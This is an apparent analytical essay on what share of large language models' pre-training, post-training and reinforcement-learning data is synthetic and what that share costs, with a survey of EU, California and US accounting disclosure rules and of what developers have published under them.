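Controlled experiments could narrow the range if they showed that models get much worse above some synthetic share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Meta, 2025), the largest published experiment, trained more than 1,000 models on natural web text, rewritten web text, model-written textbooks and mixtures of these. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds natural text reached the same validation loss, a measure of how badly they predict held-out text, 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster than those trained on natural text. The best share of rewritten text varied with model size and data budget but settled at around 30%.

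That 30% is the best single guide to what a developer might choose, but it applies only to rewritten text and to validation loss. Textbook-style text did notably worse on its own. A developer that cares most about mathematics or code could reasonably accept a higher loss on ordinary text in return for better reasoning.

For Phi-4, Microsoft chose a training mix with more web text than the mix with the highest average benchmark score, because it wanted the model to know more facts. Abdin and colleagues held code and acquired sources at 25% of training and varied the other 75%. Compared with the final mix, filling that 75% entirely with purely synthetic text raised the average benchmark score by 0.8 points but lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by 3.0. Combining synthetic text with filtered web pages left the average unchanged and raised the TriviaQA score by 6.9.

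Removing human web text altogether caused a much larger loss of knowledge. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data, with more than 20 passes through each source, beat its predecessor by 12.1 points on a coding test but lost to it by 14.8 points on TriviaQA. Replacing half of the data with rewritten web pages cut the TriviaQA deficit to 7.7 points. So a share near 100% is possible, but a company selling a general-purpose assistant would have good reason to avoid it. The Baguettotron results don't change this conclusion much. Those models match or trail others trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens, which is impressively efficient but weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

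Near the end of training, the choice between real and synthetic text may hardly matter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared three ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model for 10 billion tokens: on real web text, on synthetic questions and answers written from the same documents, and on a mixture of the two. Average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, up from 0.373 before this stage. The researchers chose the real text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

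Results also depend on how the synthetic text was made, so a limit found with one method may not hold for another. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, compares the company's rewriting method with NVIDIA's. Models trained on BeyondWeb scored 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points higher than those trained on NVIDIA's data at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. But Meta's researchers found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training data. This weakens the argument that frontier developers must use more synthetic text because they have better models to write it.

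The case for a high share is strongest when human text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a 400-million-parameter model that had only 1.2 billion tokens of human text, 15% of the ideal amount for its size. Repeating that text until the model stopped improving helped as much as about 7.9 billion tokens of fresh text would have. Adding generated versions raised that figure to 17.9 billion and closed 44% of the benchmark gap with a model that had enough fresh text. Similarly, Moonshot AI found for Kimi K2 that training ten times on the same knowledge text gave 23.8% accuracy on a factual test, while training once on each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9%.

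The best share should therefore depend on how often a developer would otherwise have to repeat its human text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tests this idea with 192 training runs that combine six shares of rewritten text, eight limits on repetition and four model sizes. It defines each share as a fraction of the tokens in the training stream. This is the usual unit in mixing experiments, so the figure to compare with Meta's 30% is Phi-4's 55%, not its 18%.

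The synthetic share of a corpus is also a poor measure of how much the synthetic text affects the model. NVIDIA generated 35 billion tokens of factual questions from Wikipedia, about 0.2% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus. When it added this data to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of a factual test rose from 40% to 50%.

### Model collapse

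The best-known argument against a high synthetic share is that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

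Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing the old data was the problem. They trained small language models on children's stories and, instead of throwing out the earlier data, added each generation's output to it. Performance got worse when new data replaced old, but not when it accumulated. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they also proved how the error grows. If E is the first generation's error, then after n generations it is:

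With replacement: E × n

With accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65 × E

After ten generations, replacing the data each time multiplies the error by 10, while accumulating it multiplies the error by about 1.55. By then 90% of the accumulated data is synthetic, yet the error is still limited. The proof doesn't carry over directly to large language models, and it doesn't show that synthetic data improves a model. But it shows that a high synthetic share alone needn't cause collapse, provided the real data is kept.

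Developers' methods are also less recursive than either experiment. NVIDIA and DatologyAI start from human web pages each time they generate text, and filter the results. The collapse experiments more closely resemble what could happen to the web, where new pages written by AI become source material for later models.

### AI-written pages on the web

All the shares above count only the synthetic text that developers added on purpose. Web crawls bring in more, and nobody labels it. DeepSeek added no synthetic text on purpose when pre-training DeepSeek-V3, but it acknowledged that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

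Measurements of AI writing on the web depend heavily on what counts as an AI-written page. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classified an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed most of its text to a model. By that standard, about half of new articles were AI-generated by late 2024, and the share then levelled off. Ahrefs, which makes search marketing tools, checked 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI-generated text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written.

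Detectors make mistakes too. Graphite's detector labeled about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT's release as AI-generated, though people had almost certainly written them. That error is small compared with a finding of 50%, but detectors may be less accurate on text that comes from newer models or that a person has edited.

Even if half of new articles are AI-written, the share in a training corpus is much lower, because most crawled text is older. NVIDIA's 110 Common Crawl snapshots run from 2013 to mid-2025, and only 21 date from after ChatGPT's release. If half the text in those 21 were AI-written and every snapshot contributed equally, this uncounted AI text would make up about 10% of the crawled text. The true share is probably lower, since recent snapshots also contain many old pages, although filters that favour clear and fluent writing could raise it. The share will also rise as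 developers add the newer crawls they need to cover recent events.

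## The synthetic share of post-training data

People wrote much of the earliest post-training data by hand, but in the recipes that developers publish today, models write most of it. The most precise figure dates from 2024. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA puts the synthetic share of its post-training data at over 98% and the human contribution at about 20,000 annotated examples. The sizes of the training stages make it possible to check this:

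| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code | 800,000 |
| General fine-tuning | 200,000 |
| First preference training | 160,000 |
| Further preference training | 300,000 |
| **Total** | **1,460,000** |

Human share = 20,000 / 1,460,000 = 1.4%

That leaves 98.6% for synthetic data, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure. But more than half of the examples are code, and without the code stage the synthetic share would be 97%. NVIDIA also used several public datasets, some of which people had annotated, and the 20,000 human-made examples don't seem to include them. If as few as 9,200 of the other examples were human-made, the human share would reach 2%. Many of the synthetic examples start with a question that a real chatbot user typed.

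The 20,000 human examples had far more influence than their share of the data suggests. In about half of them, annotators rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to discard weak model-written dialogues. When a question had no checkable solution, NVIDIA also used the reward model to choose the better of two model-written answers. About 10,000 human-rated examples therefore guided the choice in most of the 460,000 preference examples.

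NVIDIA had first tried an ordinary language model as the judge. On a test with answers that are hard to tell apart, that judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. The human ratings don't account for the whole difference, because NVIDIA built the reward model on its own 340-billion-parameter model. Still, dropping the 1.4% would have reduced the data's usefulness by much more than 1.4%.

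### Newer open recipes

NVIDIA no longer gives a single percentage, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists many of the fine-tuning datasets with their sizes and usually the models that wrote them:

| Subject | Examples | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without proofs | 3.7 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI |
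| Chip design | 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Command-line tasks | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Safety | 135,000 | Not fully stated |
| Code for graphics chips | about 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Long research tasks | 21,700 | GPT-OSS-120B |

Models wrote at least part of nearly all of these 9 million examples, but in some they wrote the question rather than the answer. For chip design, NVIDIA took working designs from open-source projects and had models write specifications for them or add bugs to them. The model in training is given the specification or the buggy design, and the original human-written design serves as the correct answer.

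Post-training datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets. NVIDIA's two fine-tuning stages could have used at most 70 billion tokens, or 0.35% of the 20 trillion used in pre-training.

Paid human work enters this recipe mainly as tasks. Data vendors helped NVIDIA prepare questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and the vendor AfterQuery supplied office assignments. Models then answered the questions and completed the assignments, and NVIDIA trained on the transcripts. A short round of training on the office transcripts before a later stage raised the model's final score on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, to 46.7, compared with 35.3 without it. Measuring the synthetic share by who wrote the answers would miss the human contribution to that gain, because models wrote the transcripts.

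*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the next model's fine-tuning data was also "mostly" synthetic. For mathematics and science, NVIDIA kept the old problems but had a newer model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, write new solutions. A second pass through the earlier solutions, mainly from DeepSeek V4 Pro, had helped little, whereas the new ones kept helping over several passes. Synthetic shares of post-training data are therefore hard to compare for the same reason as pre-training shares: they can depend on whether repeated tokens are counted once or every time the model sees them.

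These recipes still use small amounts of human preference data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference set has 38,459 training records. Meta collected 37 times as many comparisons for Llama 2. At Lambert's price of $5 to $20 per comparison, HelpSteer3 would have cost roughly $190,000 to $770,000, or more if NVIDIA paid several people to judge each pair.

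NVIDIA has also used HelpSteer3 more than once. It trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data and part of a public collection of 140,000 preferences, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reusing the same mixture. The public preferences come from unpaid human visitors to a chatbot comparison site. However, Nemotron 3.5 Super's training included newly collected preference data, though NVIDIA doesn't say how much.

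Other open developers have done without human judges in different ways. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one and assumed that the large model's were better. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on about 800,000 examples, mostly model-written, and had another of its models judge 66,000 pairs of answers. People still helped, for example by making some of the model's early solutions more readable. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI invented more than 20,000 software tools, had models play both the users and the assistant, and kept the conversations that a model judge approved. None of these developers gives a synthetic share for post-training as a whole.

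### What closed developers disclose

The system cards of closed models show only that both human and synthetic data are present. Anthropic's cards mention workers who choose between answers and also describe training on AI feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists material from "human trainers" among the model's data sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card lists human preference data alongside examples of instructions and tool use.

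These statements rule out a synthetic share of 0% or 100% for Anthropic, but they don't narrow the range further. They also don't specify whether a person wrote an answer, corrected a model's answer or only chose between two. A developer could move almost all of its annotation budget from writing answers to choosing between them, and the description in its card would still be accurate.

### Reinforcement learning

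The synthetic share of a training set is clear when the set is a fixed list of examples. In reinforcement learning, the share depends on how many times the model attempts each task. Each step of Nemotron 3.5 Super's main reinforcement learning stage used 512 tasks with 16 attempts at each. Over 120 steps, that comes to 983,040 attempts.

If people wrote every task and the model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each, 16 of every 17 items would be synthetic, or 94%. With 64 attempts per task, the share would be 98.5% for the same amount of human work.

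Often nobody paid for the tasks either. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 93,244 tasks, in seven groups, that NVIDIA released from Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning. The mathematics problems come from existing public collections. One pass through the set, at 16 attempts per task, would produce about 1.5 million attempts.

The synthetic share can vary widely depending on the unit used to measure it. In a hypothetical example, lawyers write 1,000 tasks with rubrics, and the developer pays $1,800 for each, the price of three hours of an attorney's time at the top advertised rate. Each task and its rubric total 1,000 tokens. The model goes through the set ten times and makes 16 attempts at each task per pass, for a total of 160,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A second model reads every attempt and writes a short grade.

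The example uses the July 2026 computing prices that *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists for a 32-billion-parameter model, which are $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million tokens written.

| Unit | Tasks and rubrics | Attempts | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 160,000 | 99.4% |
| Tokens | 1 million | 1.6 billion | 99.9% |
| Dollars | $1.8 million | about $1,500 | 0.1% |

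The cost of the attempts includes grading but not the computing needed to update the model. A frontier model might cost fifty times as much to run, which would raise the cost of the attempts to about $77,000, still only 4% of the total. Human data therefore accounts for almost all of the training run's cost, even though almost all of its tokens are synthetic.

It isn't obvious which of a model's attempts to count as training data. When all 16 attempts at a task get the same score, none beats the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. For one specialist version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had the model try each programming problem eight times and removed the problems it always solved, which left about 3,500. NVIDIA used these trial attempts to choose the training problems but didn't include the attempts in the training set.

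NVIDIA's last major stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super is harder still to classify. The model, called the student, answers a prompt, and a specialist version of it, called the teacher, scores the answer token by token:

Signal = ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a 60% chance and the student gives it 30%, the signal is ln 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the percentages are reversed, the signal is −0.69. Models wrote all the text and supplied all the feedback across about 56,000 answers.

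But one of the teachers had learned from a reward model trained with human preference data. NVIDIA sent that teacher 20% of the prompts in the first half of the stage and 30% in the second. Human preferences therefore still affected the final model, through the reward model and then the teacher, even though the stage's data would normally count as 100% synthetic.

### Human and model labels on the same budget

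The published shares show how often developers use models in place of people, but not whether they lose anything by doing so. *Human or Synthetic?*, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tests this most directly for preference data, because it compares the two sources at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of examples.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts. To make a synthetic pair for the first task, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona and wrote a conversation ending in two alternative replies. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the replies 32 times, in random order, and the reply it chose most often was labeled the better one. Each pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, nearly all of it for judging. With one comparison instead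 of 32, a helpfulness pair would have cost about $0.0005.

They assumed each human pair cost $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowd workers for an earlier dataset. So $100 bought either 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They tested both sources at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. They then used a separate model to judge each trained model's win rate, which is how often its answer beat a reference answer from the original human dataset.

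At every budget where both were tested, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more could make results worse. Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Human data from HelpSteer3 had almost no effect up to $1,000, but results kept improving with more spending, and at $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

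On summaries, training on human data never worked as well as training on synthetic data. The best win rates for Llama 3.1 were 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Training Qwen 2.5 on 230 human pairs cut its win rate from 41% to 20%, and it recovered only after about 6,000 pairs.

When a $13,000 budget was split between human and model labels, Llama 3.1's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56%, lower than with either source alone. But that experiment split the money without considering which comparisons needed a human label. Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, chose whether a person or a model should label each comparison, and the resulting reward models beat those trained on either source alone. Human labels may therefore be worth paying for on some comparisons, even if they aren't on a random sample.

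Human data also varied a lot in quality. One of the human datasets was built by treating Reddit votes on comments as preferences, though a joke can get more votes than a useful answer. Models trained on this dataset ended up worse than untrained ones.

Frontier developers can still have good reason to pay for human data. They spend far more than $400, so they need a source that still helps after the cheap gains have run out, and in the study that source was human data for helpfulness. The study used small models, including the one that generated the synthetic text, and a stronger generator might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve. The evaluation also relied on a model judge, which Banerjee and colleagues compared with two human annotators who had co-written the study, using 50 answers per task. The judge agreed with the annotators 66% to 78% of the time, and the annotators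 agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

At Lambert's $5 to $20 per comparison, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $50,000 to $200,000 instead of $13,000, which would favor synthetic data even more. But the $0.0102 price excludes the human work that made the generator and the judge usable. A frontier developer also can't always use a stronger model as the judge.

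Other studies find a similar gap in price. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid $0.0011 for each preference label from GPT-4o and $0.0023 for each written answer. *ALMA* (2024) reports coming close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct with fewer than 10,000 human-labelled examples, under 1% of the usual amount. The model generated its own training data over 11 rounds, and models did the scoring in that study too.

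In simpler labelling work, what a model is asked can matter as much as who does the labelling. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained small classifiers to find anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They paid $316 for 3,800 human labels, or 8.3 cents each, and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 comments, or about a tenth of a cent each. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the human labels.

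That advantage depended on splitting the task into two questions, whether a comment mentions immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays the groups negatively. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 was given a single combined question, and it flagged 30% of the comments as hostile, compared with 22% with two questions. An open model given the same two questions matched human labels but did not beat them. Hakimi and colleagues also needed people to establish which classifier was right, and used 1,200 comments that had each been labelled by several annotators. Preference judgements on long professional answers are a different task, so these results are only indirect evidence about what frontier developers buy.

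### Human data that models help to make

Chatbots write part of some of the human data that developers buy. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a paid summarizing task. They combined a text classifier with keystroke records, which can show that a worker pasted in a summary instead of typing it. A follow-up study found a rate of about 30% on another platform, Prolific. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by roughly half.

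These rates come from small studies of low-paid, anonymous work with early chatbots, and no vendor or frontier developer has published a rate for its own experts. The rate among experts could be lower, because vendors check their work more closely and experts have more to lose. It could also be higher, because current models write better drafts than those of 2023, and a lawyer who has to write a rubric with a hundred criteria has a strong incentive to let a chatbot write the first draft.

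Ordinary quality checks may not catch crowd workers who use chatbots. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of how people and models label restaurant reviews, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues filtered out crowd workers who finished unusually fast. A worker who asks a chatbot and then waits a few minutes would pass that test.

Companies can also give data workers models to help with their work. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs to the people it paid to review code. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, but doesn't say how much of that spending goes into the data it sells. If a model writes the first draft and a person corrects it, the developer pays for human work, but the model may have written most of the text.

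In the restaurant study, an expert reviewed 1,435 existing labels, accepted 1,333, changed 92 and removed 10. A model hadn't produced the original labels, but if it had, the 93% that the expert accepted would have been synthetic, even though the expert had checked the full dataset. "Human-reviewed" would describe such a dataset much better than "human" or "synthetic".

### Distillation from rivals' models

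Output from another company's model is a form of synthetic data, and developers have good reason not to report training on it. This training is often called distillation, even when the new model learns only from the other model's written answers and not from its probabilities. NVIDIA can name the models it used because they were openly available, but it still has to comply with licences. From a public set of more than 97,000 research transcripts, it kept about 21,700 after removing those whose sources weren't cleared for commercial use.

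OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so a competitor that reported training on that output would be admitting to a breach of contract. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,500 tokens, that would be about 40 billion tokens, as much as NVIDIA used to fine-tune one of its specialist teachers. These are accusations from competitors, and Anthropic's figure is for exchanges collected, an unknown share of which went into training.

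Outsiders can't easily determine the synthetic share by examining the finished model. A model that writes like ChatGPT, or even calls itself ChatGPT, may have picked that up from the many web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers. Also, if a contractor hired to write example answers for one developer copies them from another developer's chatbot, the first developer ends up distilling a rival's model and recording the copied answers as human data.

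## What disclosure rules require and what they have produced

Since August 2025, developers who release a general-purpose model in the European Union have had to publish a summary of its training data. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. Both require a developer to state whether it used synthetic data, but not how much, and neither requires it to disclose what it spent on human data. Listed companies must also publish accounts, but US accounting rules have no separate category for data purchases.

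### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those who give their models away, to publish a summary of the model's training content by the time it is released. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover both pre-training and post-training. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

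Providers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, which are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard points out that these bands often group very different models together. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion would both fall in the top band. The total combines all sources, and the Commission states that it does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

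Providers say whether they used synthetic data and, if so, whether it was text, images, audio or video. They also name the models that produced it, if those models are on the market, and describe any others. The Commission asks for this information partly to reveal when developers use distillation. The names could show that a developer had trained on a rival's output, but not how much of it.

The Commission defines synthetic data narrowly. Its definition covers outputs of "another AI model" used directly for training, including AI feedback, but not data that a model only cleaned or enriched. The 1.28 trillion tokens of web code that NVIDIA cleaned up with a language model would probably not count. It is unclear whether a rewritten web page would. The word "another" also seems to exclude a model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Synthetic datasets that anyone can download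 go in a separate section of the form, for publicly available datasets. A developer could therefore train on trillions of tokens of NVIDIA's rewritten pages and still truthfully answer "No" to the question about synthetic data.

The Commission puts datasets "labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" under other sources, along with material such as digitised books, instead of giving paid human work its own section. Providers tick yes or no and write a description, but they don't have to give the number of workers, their pay or the vendors' names.

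The Commission's AI Office checks whether providers have filled in the summary form properly, which they can do without giving any percentages. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand corrections and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, more than OpenAI expected to spend on data in 2025. According to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, the news site Euractiv has reported that the office is investigating compliance.

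### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid (California Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency*, 2024). Popular AI counts 12 topics that a developer must cover on its website, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

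The last of the 12 topics, as worded in Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A developer would answer yes whether it had one model-written training example or an entirely synthetic corpus. None of the topics covers paid human work. A developer that bought rubrics from a data vendor would have to disclose that it had purchased data, but would give the same answer if it had bought only a newspaper archive.

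AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a state assembly committee expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Developers have to post their answers but don't have to file records that would let the department check them.

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI argued that AB 2013 violates the company's right to free speech, takes its property without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. On the early record, Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard arguments on 18 November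 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain unresolved whichever side wins. Even if California wins, developers won't have to disclose what share of their training data is synthetic, because AB 2013 doesn't require it. A broad ruling for xAI could have a greater effect on what the public learns, since it would make a stricter law harder to defend. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

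### What the five developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) have all published EU summaries, but none gives the share of training data that is synthetic or any sum of money. The answers below come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, and Meta's summary for Muse Spark.

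| Developer | Synthetic data | Paid human work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text, images, video and audio from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models | "OpenAI and our vendors create data", some of it with experienced professionals |
| Anthropic | Text and images from unnamed models, some of them its own unreleased ones | Preference data, with no mention of who supplied it |
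| Google | Data from the Gemini 3 family, and possibly from fine-tuned internal models | Human-preference data, and data from its workforce |
| Meta | Ideal responses, "golden training datasets" and image captions from unnamed models | Outside vendors and its own staff curate and enrich data |
| xAI | Text, images, video and audio from Grok 4.3 and unnamed other models | Employees, "tutors" and third parties create data |

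OpenAI gives the most informative answer on human work. It describes data made with professionals to represent "real-world knowledge work", which is consistent with what data vendors report about their sales. OpenAI also states that its answers on types and quantities of data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers can't tell whether the balance between human and synthetic data changed between releases.

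When asked which models it had used, Anthropic listed kinds of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models. The Commission expects commissioned human data to be listed under "other sources", but Anthropic listed only physical texts there. It listed preference data elsewhere in the form, as a type of content. Readers couldn't tell from this summary that Anthropic pays data workers, though the company says so in its system cards.

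Meta ticked "No" for other sources, yet it describes its data as enriched by "external vendor networks and Meta personnel". It may have reported the vendors' work under private third-party datasets, where it repeats that description. A "No" for other sources therefore isn't evidence that a company used no paid human work.

xAI's tutors used the company's own models to produce text and audio conversations for training. Those conversations are paid human work and synthetic data at once. xAI reports them under synthetic data, but another company could reasonably have put them under other sources, so even exact figures from the two companies wouldn't be comparable.

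Google has one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to the summary, the synthetic data came from the "Gemini 3 family of models", so a newer model may have been trained on an older one's output, but the summary doesn't identify which models.

The California statements are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Its whole answer on synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It also mentions information from human trainers and datasets containing "trillions of tokens".

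On its own transparency page, Meta says it uses synthetic data, for example, to add labels or make up for a shortage of some kinds of data. It also says it trains its AI "mostly using unlabeled data". That is the closest any of these statements comes to a proportion, but it doesn't show how much of the data is synthetic, because unlabelled data can include web pages that a model has rewritten.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the style and formatting of Anthropic's California statement that Claude wrote it, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic wasn't treating the law seriously. A model-written disclosure can still be accurate, so this is weak evidence about the content. Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expected other developers to base their own statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's after waiting to see what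 the largest companies would do. If so, short, general answers will become normal unless California objects.

### How outsiders grade the disclosures

By December 2026 AIAL had found 80 EU summaries and listed another 46 models that it thought should have one. It grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron | A+ | A+ |
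| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

Phi-4 has the worst pair of grades on AIAL's list, although Microsoft's technical report on the model has the clearest published table of synthetic pre-training data. The grades measure how well a developer has answered the Commission's questions, which are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. They are a poor guide to whether anyone can calculate how much of a model's training data is synthetic, and a voluntary technical report can be far more useful for that than a legally required summary.

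The answers about synthetic data fall short even of what the form asks for. On AIAL's page for *Claude Opus 5*, the section on synthetic and other data scores 31 out of 100 for completeness. Requiring more detail might not produce it. The Commission already requires large providers to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content. In August, after assessing 38 summaries, AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites. OpenAI's September summary still describes only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

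Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had added questions about data acquisition and included new companies, so the drop doesn't show how much disclosure by the same developers changed. They found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

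xAI scored 14, the joint lowest total. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives it zero on how it acquired its data, because it had provided no information. That question covers whether a developer pays people to create or annotate data and whether it uses models to generate data. xAI's EU summary of August 2026 answers yes to both. Its California disclosure also names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material, as Popular AI notes. The two laws have therefore brought out more than the index found, though only in general terms.

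### What US accounting rules require

US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it they spend on data. A new standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, will require listed companies to break down the main expense lines in their income statements, starting with their annual reports for 2027. Most companies will publish those reports in early 2028.

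The standard has categories for purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and a similar charge for oil and gas production. Amortization spreads the cost of something like a patent over several years. A company describes whatever is left in words, without having to itemize it. In an invented example, a developer reports $10 billion of research and development:

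| Category | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $3.0 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.0 billion |
| Amortization of intangible assets | $0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion |

Payments to data vendors would normally fall in the last row, along with rented computing. The company could describe that row as "computing, data and professional services" and give no separate amounts. If it treated a licensed archive as an intangible asset, the cost would be spread over several years under amortization, mixed with patents and acquired software. If it employed its annotators directly, their pay would move to the first row. The cost of generating synthetic data could fall in the second row or the last, depending on whether the company owned its computers.

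An older standard, Accounting Standards Update 2023-07, could reveal more. It is already in force and requires a listed company to publish the significant expense categories that its top decision-maker regularly receives for each part of the business. If a chief executive regularly received a report with a line for data spending, and the amount was significant, the company might have to publish it. But management decides how to arrange those reports, and a company that includes data spending under research would have no separate figure to publish.

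### The case for secrecy

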